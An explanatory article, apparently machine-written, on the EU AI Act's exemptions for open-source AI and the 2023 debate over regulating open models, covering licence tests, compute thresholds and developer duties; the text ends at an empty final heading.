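# Open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act and the debate over open models

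## What the AI Act exempts and what it still requires

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties take effect in stages over the following four years. Four provisions, Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6), give lighter treatment to free and open-source AI, meaning AI that a developer publishes under a licence letting anyone use, change and share it. None of them exempts open-source AI from the whole Act, and the two that matter most to developers of large models stop applying once a model counts as posing systemic risk. Open-source companies, researchers and safety advocates have argued since 2023 over how much relief the law should give.

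### Systems, models and providers

The Act regulates most AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Anyone supplying a system for these uses must first show that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 50 sets transparency duties for a further group, requiring that chatbots be clearly identified as machines and that AI-generated images and text be detectable as artificial. The remaining systems carry no requirements. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it expected 85% of AI systems to fall into this group, according to its answers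 to frequently asked questions.

These levels apply to AI systems, which are working applications such as chatbots or hiring tools. A model is the component of a system that makes predictions or generates output, and it consists largely of weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, because many companies build systems on models they did not make and need to know what those models can and cannot do.

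The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10^23 and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act itself presumes systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to enforcing the Act as the guidelines interpret it.

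The duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or organisation that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so uploading weights to a public repository can count as placing a model on the market. The provider is then the uploader, not the site hosting the files. When a collaboration or consortium commissions a model, its coordinator is usually the provider.

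Most people who adapt an existing model do not take on a provider's obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines confirms that modifying or fine-tuning a model does not automatically make someone its provider. Under the guidelines, the threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute, which few modifications do.

### Open-source systems and components

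Article 2(12), the most broadly worded of the four provisions, exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the entire Act unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. The current text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

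The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) relieves developers of few obligations, despite its broad wording. An open-source program that ranks job applicants is still a high-risk system if its developer offers it for recruitment. An open-source chatbot must still tell people that it is a chatbot. An open-source spam filter is exempt, but a proprietary one would face almost no requirements either, because it belongs to the group without requirements. For spam filters, the exemption removes little more than Article 4, which requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI.

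A high-risk system usually contains software that other people wrote, and Article 25(4) requires its provider to agree in writing with each supplier on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt. Without this exemption, every firm that built a popular software library into a medical device could ask the library's maintainer for a contract. DATUREX's *Recital 89*, a copy of the explanatory paragraph behind the rule, also encourages open-source developers to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or a dataset.

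The exemption from the rule on written agreements does not cover general-purpose models. If a developer openly releases one and someone else builds it into a hiring tool, the rule still applies to the developer. It is unclear how the developer would make agreements with strangers who downloaded the weights.

### Open general-purpose models

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, and Article 54 adds a fifth for providers outside the EU. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open models from three of these five duties. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers also have additional duties.

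| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream developers, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, Article 54 (non-EU providers only) | No | Yes |
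| Notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity, Articles 52 and 55 | No | Yes |

The first lifted duty is to keep an up-to-date file on how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The second is to give companies building systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Both duties appear in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The third is to appoint an authorised representative, who checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office on the provider's behalf. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the representative's tasks in full. This duty applies only to developers outside the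 EU, so the exemption saves American or Chinese developers the cost of the appointment but changes nothing for a French one.

The exemption applies only if the licence allows free access, use, modification and redistribution, the provider does not charge for the model, and the weights are public together with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of building it into a system. This is much the same information that a downstream developer would have wanted from the formal documentation, so the exemption mainly lets an open developer withhold its account of training, testing and evaluation.

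Lawmakers justified the exemption partly by the contribution of open models to research and growth, and partly by the transparency that comes with publishing them. Two duties still apply because that transparency is limited. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Someone who downloads a set of weights can run and study the model, but cannot tell from the weights which books, websites or images it was trained on.

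The provider of an open model must still have a copyright policy. In particular, it must detect and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining under the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Article 53(3) still requires it to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. Providers can show that they comply through the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice or by other adequate means.

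The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, which can be before training has finished. It must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Some of these duties are harder to carry out once others have copies of the weights, but the exemption does not account for this.

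A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. Citing safety measures does not help, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage a systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

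### Three models and what their developers owe

The guidelines' annex contains a formula for estimating the training compute of a large language model of the common "dense" kind, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the weights. The three models below are illustrations, and each developer is assumed to meet the licence and other conditions.

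Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This is under the 10^23 threshold, so the model would normally not count as general-purpose, and its developer would have no obligations under Articles 53 to 55. But the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and a true figure 30% higher would be about 1.1 × 10^23, which is above the threshold.

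Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well inside the general-purpose range and below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the model is released under an open licence, its developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under a closed licence, the developer would also have to prepare documentation for regulators and for downstream providers, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

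Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the systemic-risk threshold. Its developer must meet every obligation in the table, even if the model has an open licence.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model exceeds the lower threshold. One of the real models in the annex has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so it stays below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

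The formula can also understate the compute that counts toward the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission counts cumulative compute, including what a provider uses to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if its developer had used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to generate such data.

The same arithmetic shows why fine-tuners rarely become providers. Adapting the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, while the threshold of a third of the original compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 500 times as much.

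### The separate exclusion for research

The Act's research exemptions are separate from its open-source provisions, though the two are easy to confuse because university groups and non-profit laboratories often publish their models openly. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

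These exclusions depend on a model's purpose and stage of development, not on its licence. A laboratory can keep a research model entirely secret and still fall outside the Act. The exclusions also remove every duty, including the copyright policy and the training summary, whereas the open-source exemption for general-purpose models removes three. A developer cannot get the research exclusion just by writing "research only" into a licence, because the model's purpose must actually be research. Such a clause also disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption, which requires the licence to allow commercial use.

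The Commission raised the lower threshold to 10^23 from a smaller figure in an earlier proposal. It had concluded that several of the smaller models on its reference list were not typical of what the Act should cover, because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, including small open-source developers, though actual fines can be lower.

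Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Their providers need not retrain them where that is impossible for past actions, or where the data records are missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. The European Commission treats all versions a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a version released under a new name in late 2026 may still have until August 2027.

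In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left Articles 2(12), 53 and 54 unchanged. It also kept Article 51, which contains the 10^25 threshold, and Articles 55 and 101, which cover systemic-risk duties and fines. It replaced the opening of Article 25(4), but the new wording, published in the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, keeps the exemption for open-source components. Breaches of Article 25(4) are now punishable by fines, which makes the exemption more valuable to those it covers. The amending law postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

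One amendment narrows the exemption for open-source systems without changing its text. It adds to Article 5 a ban, applying from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on supplying them covers systems intended for that purpose, and also systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover systems that fall under Article 5, so an open-source image generator has to meet the same test as a commercial one. In one concession to openness, the amending law's recitals say that what counts as a reasonable correction when people get around the safeguards depends partly on how the developer released the system, such as through an open-source release.

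## What counts as a free and open-source model

Article 53(2) of the Act requires a free and open-source licence but hardly explains what one is. Paragraphs 76 to 92 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out three tests, which cover the licence, making money from the model and what the developer publishes. A model that fails any of them gets no exemption, even if anyone can download its weights. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could decide some of the harder cases below differently.

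### The three tests

The four rights are access, use, modification and redistribution, and a licence must grant all of them to qualify. Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without payment. The developer may verify users' identity for safety reasons but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Use means that the developer will not invoke its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. People must also be free to modify the model and to redistribute the original or their own version, even under proprietary terms. The licence may still require credit for the original developer, or "share-alike", which obliges people to release their versions under the same or comparable terms.

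The second test rules out monetisation, which the Commission defines more broadly than charging a price. Advertising can count. Requiring people to hand over personal data to get the model also counts, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A developer whose download page collects email addresses for a sales team would therefore lose the exemption. Transactions between microenterprises, which EU rules define as firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million, do not count as monetisation.

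The third test requires the developer to publish the weights, architecture and usage information clearly enough that others can run the model and build on it. It does not require publishing the training code or training data.

The Commission's own examples settle most of the simpler cases.

| How the developer releases the model | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For research only | No | The right of use must cover commercial use |
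| Free for academics, paid for firms | No | Dual licensing is monetisation |
| Only on the developer's own website, with paid advertising | No | Advertising counts as payment |
| Free, but users must buy support or maintenance | No | The purchase is a condition of access |
| Free weights, with optional paid support or a premium version | Yes | Nobody has to buy anything |

The Commission's example of a research-only clause permits use "solely for non-commercial, non-revenue generating, research purposes". The advertising rule rarely disqualifies a model by itself, because a model available only through a website usually has no public weights and fails the third test anyway. The rule matters when the weights can be downloaded only from the developer's own advertising-funded site.

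The exemption allows the common business model of releasing weights for free and selling an optional service. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, changes and redistribution. Meta could sell hosted access to Muse Glimmer, or a better version of it, without losing the exemption.

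### Licences with a size limit

Several of the best-known open-weight models come with licences that treat large companies differently. The "Additional Commercial Terms" section of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires a company to ask Meta for a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released the model. The Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence and makes no exception for high ones, so Meta cannot claim the exemption for models under this licence, even though the threshold affects very few companies.

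The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has used two licences, and probably only one of them counts as free and open-source. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence. The modification requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" on its interface. This licence probably qualifies, because the added condition demands only a form of credit, and the Commission allows attribution requirements. The user threshold counts against it, but the Commission's example of a forbidden threshold is one above which users need an additional licence, and no user of K2 needs Moonshot's permission.

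The licence for the next model, Kimi K3, almost certainly fails, because the Commission expressly disqualifies licences that require separate commercial terms for specific uses. Under the licence, reproduced on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, a business that sells access to hosted models "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* called the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, noted that the K3 licence is no longer labelled a modified MIT licence.

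Meta has also moved to a new licence for its larger models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". If the remaining developers must pay or ask permission, Muse Spark Open, like Llama, does not count as free and open-source. But the licence may make no difference for models of this size. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, The Next Web expects a frontier release to count as a model with systemic risk, which rules out the exemption.

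### Licences with banned uses

A Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, lets anyone use, alter and share a model but bans a list of harmful uses, and requires anyone who shares the model to apply the same bans. The BigScience research project wrote one for its language model BLOOM in 2022, and early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were released under another.

The guidelines do not make clear whether a licence that bans certain uses qualifies. Under paragraph 80, the licence should allow use "without any restrictions besides restrictions ensuring attribution" and share-alike distribution. A list of banned uses serves neither purpose. Under paragraph 84, however, developers may add "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria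 that do not single out particular users. *EU Commission* (2025), an overview of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, mentions this permission but does not discuss whether it is consistent with paragraph 80.

Paragraph 84 is most naturally read as an exception to paragraph 80, since otherwise it would have no effect. Redistribution is still a problem, because paragraph 82 lets people release altered versions under different terms, subject only to the restrictions that paragraph 80 allows. It does not mention the safety terms in paragraph 84. If people could drop the bans from altered versions, a RAIL would achieve little. A developer could answer that passing on the bans is a kind of share-alike, which paragraph 80 allows. But the Act itself mentions no safety exception, so a court could instead apply the stricter paragraph 80.

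Even on the lenient reading, each ban needs its own justification. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, which fails on other grounds anyway, bans "false online engagement, including fake reviews". Fake reviews cheat consumers, but it is hard to argue that they pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on helping people make weapons would be far easier to justify. The guidelines leave open whether a developer would lose the whole exemption over one overbroad ban, so a developer who wants the exemption is safest using a plain Apache or MIT licence with no bans.

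### Licences that exclude the EU

Under the Llama 4 licence, Meta also refuses to license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. This exclusion clearly fails the access test, but a developer that excludes the EU might still hope to avoid the Act altogether, which would benefit it much more than the exemption.

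Suppose an American developer supplies a model to another American firm, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. Under section 3.1.3 of the guidelines, the developer is the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties, unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover both distribution and use, including use inside other companies' products. If it does, the firm selling the product becomes the model's provider. That firm would then need a copyright policy and a training summary for a model it did not train, and it may have no way of finding out what the training data were.

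Meta's exclusion looks too narrow to have this effect. It keeps European developers from using Llama 4, but it does not apply to end users of products that contain the model, so a Californian company can build such a product and sell it to people in France. The model can therefore still reach the European market, and Meta would probably remain the provider.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

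Open licences allow people to modify models, but someone who does so normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission treats that amount as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It made the threshold relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would have caught minor changes to large models. The Commission notes that more people may cross the threshold as modifications come to use more compute.

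A modifier who does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it has to use a much lower threshold, and this could catch users of poorly documented open models. The fallback is a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. Take the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A modifier who knows those figures can train it on another 5 trillion tokens before becoming a provider:

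(1/3 × 6.3 × 10^24) ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^10) = 5 × 10^12 tokens

If the original developer never disclosed the number of tokens, and the modifier has no other way to estimate the compute, the limit falls to about 79 billion tokens:

(1/3 × 10^23) ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 7.9 × 10^10 tokens

The second limit is 63 times lower than the first, for the same model and the same work.

A modifier who becomes a provider is responsible only for the modification. The copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data the modifier added, and any documentation needs to cover only the changes. A modifier who publishes the new version under a qualifying licence can presumably claim the open-source exemption too. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and anyone who changes such a model enough to become its provider must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

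### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative is an American non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the late 1990s. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of a definition of open-source AI. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, but must describe where all the data came from and how it selected and filtered them.

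The Act requires much less disclosure of training code and data. An open developer can keep its code secret, and all it must publish about the data is a summary, which closed developers must publish too. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its image generator Muse Image, gives the total amount of each type of data only as a range, as the template asks, and nobody could rebuild a model from a summary this coarse.

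A model can meet either the Act's standard or the Open Source Initiative's definition without meeting the other. The Act is stricter about money, because charging for access ends the exemption, whereas open-source software licences have always let people sell copies. The Act may be looser about licences that ban certain uses. A RAIL fails the Open Source Initiative's definition because it does not allow use for any purpose, but it could pass under paragraph 84.

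Both standards exclude Llama, which Meta has long promoted as open source. In the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one contributor urged the open-source community to "call out Meta's open washing", and another quoted the clause excluding Europeans. Open washing means calling a model open while withholding rights or information that openness normally implies.

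### Keller's objection

Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank that took part in the 2023 campaign for lighter rules, argued that the exemption would encourage openwashing. Open Future published his analysis, *A Frankenstein-like approach*, on 14 December 2023, days after negotiators agreed on the Act. Keller supported the basic structure, with modest documentation duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for the most advanced, but he objected that lawmakers had then "bolted" an exemption for open models onto it.

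Keller reasoned that any well-run open-source project already documents its work, so exempting it from the duties would save it little work. The exemption would most benefit developers who did not want to document their models at all. They could publish the weights under an open licence and then disclose less than a closed competitor must. Keller wanted lawmakers to limit the exemption to AI systems and keep open models under the same tiered duties as other models, but lawmakers kept the exemption for models.

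The official rationale for the exemption is that open models help research and growth and are transparent once published. This partly answers Keller. Someone who downloads a model can test it independently, while customers of a closed model can test it only through the access the company gives them. But testing will not show how the developer trained the model or which problems the developer found in its own evaluations. The exemption lets the developer withhold this information, and the copyright policy and training summary it must still produce do not replace it.

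The guidelines have since weakened the other half of Keller's objection, that the exemption creates a strong incentive to misuse open licences. Keller wrote nineteen months before the Commission set out its strict tests for licences and monetisation. Llama and Kimi K3, whose developers publish the weights but keep some commercial control, now fail those tests. To qualify, a company has to let even its largest competitors use the model for free, which costs more than writing the technical documentation. The exemption is therefore unlikely to lead many companies to misuse open licences. It is more likely to result in poorer documentation from developers who would have released their models openly anyway.

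### What developers on Hugging Face do

There is little evidence so far on how open developers have responded to the Act. The most direct comes from *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), a University of Passau study of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The researchers collected the public models, datasets and demonstration apps created on the site up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine. They searched for four ways of naming the Act in about 4.2 million repository cards (the page describing a model, dataset or app), a million discussion threads and more than 70 million descriptions of changes to files.

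Two of the researchers independently sorted the matches by hand and agreed on 96% of them. They threw out more than half as irrelevant or not in English. Many of these were false hits on the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. This left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 file changes, so only about one card in 3,000 mentioned the Act.

Of those cards, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some owners declared that they complied, and others said that compliance was up to users. The researchers found that these statements dealt more with who was responsible than with what anyone had done. The owners of nine cards argued that the Act did not apply. One owner relied on the 10^23 threshold as if it were part of the Act, although it appears only in the guidelines.

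Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many developers keep quiet because they are relying on the open-source exemption, and that this reliance is often mistaken. They did not test whether the exemption explains the silence. As evidence that the reliance is often mistaken, they cite earlier studies that found many models had no model card and many datasets had no stated licence. Another study they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. A model without any licence grants none of the four rights and cannot be exempt. The exemption also could not justify complete silence from the developer of a general-purpose model, who would still have two duties.

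The figures are weak evidence of non-compliance, though. The researchers counted mentions of the Act, so they would miss a training summary that a developer published on its own website or that didn't name the law. Most of the three million models on Hugging Face are presumably either too small to count as general-purpose or light modifications of someone else's model, so their owners have nothing to report.

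The discussions contain a few signs of the Act's practical effects. Fifteen threads alleged violations, but one user opened ten of them, and other people reported that user for spam in three of them. Four of the other five threads concerned missing licences or copyright. In another thread, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced that they had deprecated both models, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act".

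## The 2023 campaign for lighter rules on open-source developers

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI and had no separate rules for models. It would have applied to an open model only once somebody built the model into a system that the law covered. Over the next two years, the EU's two legislators, the Council and the European Parliament, each extended the draft to cover models directly, including those that developers gave away. Open-source groups spent much of 2023 trying to limit that extension.

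### The Council and Parliament drafts

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022. That text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), covered any "general purpose AI system" however its provider released it, "including as open source software". The rules also applied to pre-trained models. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* had reported similar wording in a draft that France wrote in May 2022, when it chaired the Council.

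Under the Council text, a general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which the Commission would first adapt through implementing acts. The provider also had to keep technical documentation for ten years. Article 4c exempted providers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. An open-source developer could have added such an exclusion to a model card, but misuse is easy to foresee when anyone can download the model. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) called the effect on open source "unknown" and asked for an impact assessment.

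Parliament's committees agreed a text on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. Article 2(5e) of that position exempted AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk system or a system subject to the bans or transparency rules. The article's last sentence excluded foundation models, Parliament's term for what are now called general-purpose AI models, from the exemption.

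Foundation models came under a new Article 28b instead. Providers had to reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data, test the model, document it, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. The article had no size threshold and applied even to models "provided under free and open source licences".

Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) pointed out that Parliament's text contradicted itself. Under Recital 12b, publishing open-source components on a public repository did not place them on the market. If a model was a component, its developer could upload it there without triggering Article 28b, yet that article expressly included open models. The draft did not define "component", so developers could not tell which reading was right. The binding article would probably have prevailed, because recitals only help to interpret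 a law.

### LAION's letter and the coalition's paper

In spring 2023, before Parliament's text was official, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large datasets for training image models, released *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. The letter argued that rules treating every foundation model as high-risk could make open research on such models "difficult or impossible" in Europe. It asked Parliament to make compliance feasible for open-source research, to set requirements in proportion to risk, and to fund public supercomputers for research on large open models. Its supporters included the research network ELLIS, the German AI Association and Robin Rombach, who co-developed Stable Diffusion.

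The letter overstated one point, since Parliament gave foundation models their own list of duties and did not classify them all as high-risk. But LAION was right that small and specialised models would face the same list as the largest ones. Open Future partly supported the letter. In its *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), Zuzanna Warso agreed that the law should protect open development, but warned that malicious actors could exploit loopholes and that some risks need attention during a model's development.

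GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, had been lobbying on the Act since 2021. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, told policymakers in Brussels that the Act should exempt developers, and the company joined other groups in a letter to Parliament in spring 2023. On 26 July it published a longer position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. The paper addressed the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission would settle the final text, and made five requests:

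1. Define "AI component".
2. State that developing open-source components together, and publishing them in public repositories, does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Set up the AI Office that Parliament had proposed, and have it work with open-source developers.
4. Let the research exception cover limited testing in real-world conditions, such as public demonstrations of a model.
5. Set proportionate requirements for foundation models.

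In its fifth request, the coalition accepted baseline duties for all foundation models put into service or made available on the market: risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and Parliament's extra rules for generative AI. It asked that only the remaining duties in Article 28b depend on commercial deployment or on a threshold set by the AI Office. Open Future said in its announcement that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open foundation models.

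However, the second request could have made the baseline much narrower. If publishing a model in a repository did not count as placing it on the market, a volunteer group that only published models this way would not have even the baseline duties. The paper therefore asked for more relief for non-commercial developers than its fifth request suggests.

### The case that volunteers could not comply

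The coalition's main argument starts from the premise that rich companies are not the only ones building foundation models. EleutherAI worked for nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity, and by mid-2023 it had released more than two dozen language models. BigScience brought together over 1,200 researchers and trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The coalition counted several hundred open models that met Parliament's definition.

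The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, started from the opposite premise. Its *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) described the original developers as "almost exclusively large multinational companies" that could absorb the cost of compliance. This fairly described the developers of the most capable models, but Parliament's definition also covered EleutherAI's models.

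The second premise is that Article 28b required things volunteer projects do not have. The coalition gave four examples, some more convincing than others.

The paper described quality management as the biggest obstacle. Developers normally build such a system around a finished product, against which they can set standards, and rely on dedicated staff who know both the law and the technology. Research models are not developed with a single product in mind, and volunteer projects lack compliance staff. Parliament had softened this duty by letting providers experiment with how they met it, but they still had to set up a system and document their compliance.

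The coalition's objection to independent audits was weaker. Parliament's text required "the involvement of independent experts", which the coalition feared could mean paying outside specialists. The text did not require payment, and an open project could have argued that academics who examined its model were independent experts. The coalition also listed the same clause, Article 28b(2)(a), among the baseline duties it found acceptable.

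Parliament also wanted models designed so that developers could measure and log their use of energy and computing resources. Open projects often train on clusters they don't own, where only the operator can measure consumption accurately. This looks like the easiest of the four problems to solve, because a project could ask the operator for the figures as a condition of using the cluster.

The duty to keep documentation for ten years posed a harder problem. A public repository can store the files at little cost, but someone must be legally responsible for keeping them, and an informal group of developers may dissolve long before the ten years are up.

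The third premise is that the extra duties would add little safety, because outsiders can already examine open models. The coalition's example was Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into flattering portraits and produced sexualised images of women. The app used Stable Diffusion. Because LAION had published that model's training data, a journalist could search it and find images that encouraged the sexualised output, which she could not have done with a closed model.

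The Lensa case supports openness about training data more than openness about weights, and many developers who publish weights keep their data secret. The journalist also found the cause only after the app was released. Brakel and Uuk wanted checks before release, because a flaw in a general-purpose model can spread to every product built on it, and the companies building those products did not choose the model's data or design. Openness helps these companies diagnose flaws but does not ensure that anyone looks for them before release.

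The coalition concluded from these premises that imposing the same duties on all developers would push out small ones and concentrate AI in the large companies that could afford to comply. The argument is strongest for the duties on quality management and long-term record-keeping. It is a much weaker case for easing the rules on a well-funded company that publishes its weights.

### What the Future of Life Institute wanted instead

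Brakel and Uuk's proposed definition kept the Council's phrase "including as open-source software". They wanted an accredited outside body to assess every general-purpose system before it reached the market. They also wanted "know your customer" checks, in which the provider would find out how each business planned to use the system, check regularly whether it was keeping to that plan, and restrict or withdraw access if a risk appeared.

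Brakel and Uuk argued that the customer checks would be manageable because a large provider would probably need to apply them only to a select number of customers. The checks do not fit open models, because a developer who publishes weights may have no customer relationship with the people who download them and cannot take the files back. If Parliament had adopted the clause without an exception, the clause would have come close to banning open release, although Brakel and Uuk did not propose a ban.

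Their section on loopholes instead addressed the Council's Article 4c. They feared that large companies would write "not for high-risk use" into their instructions and leave compliance to smaller firms downstream. Open-source advocates could agree with them on this point. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter of 10 August to Parliament's negotiators, also opposed letting original developers escape through "a boilerplate legal disclaimer".

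### Would compliance cost only 1%?

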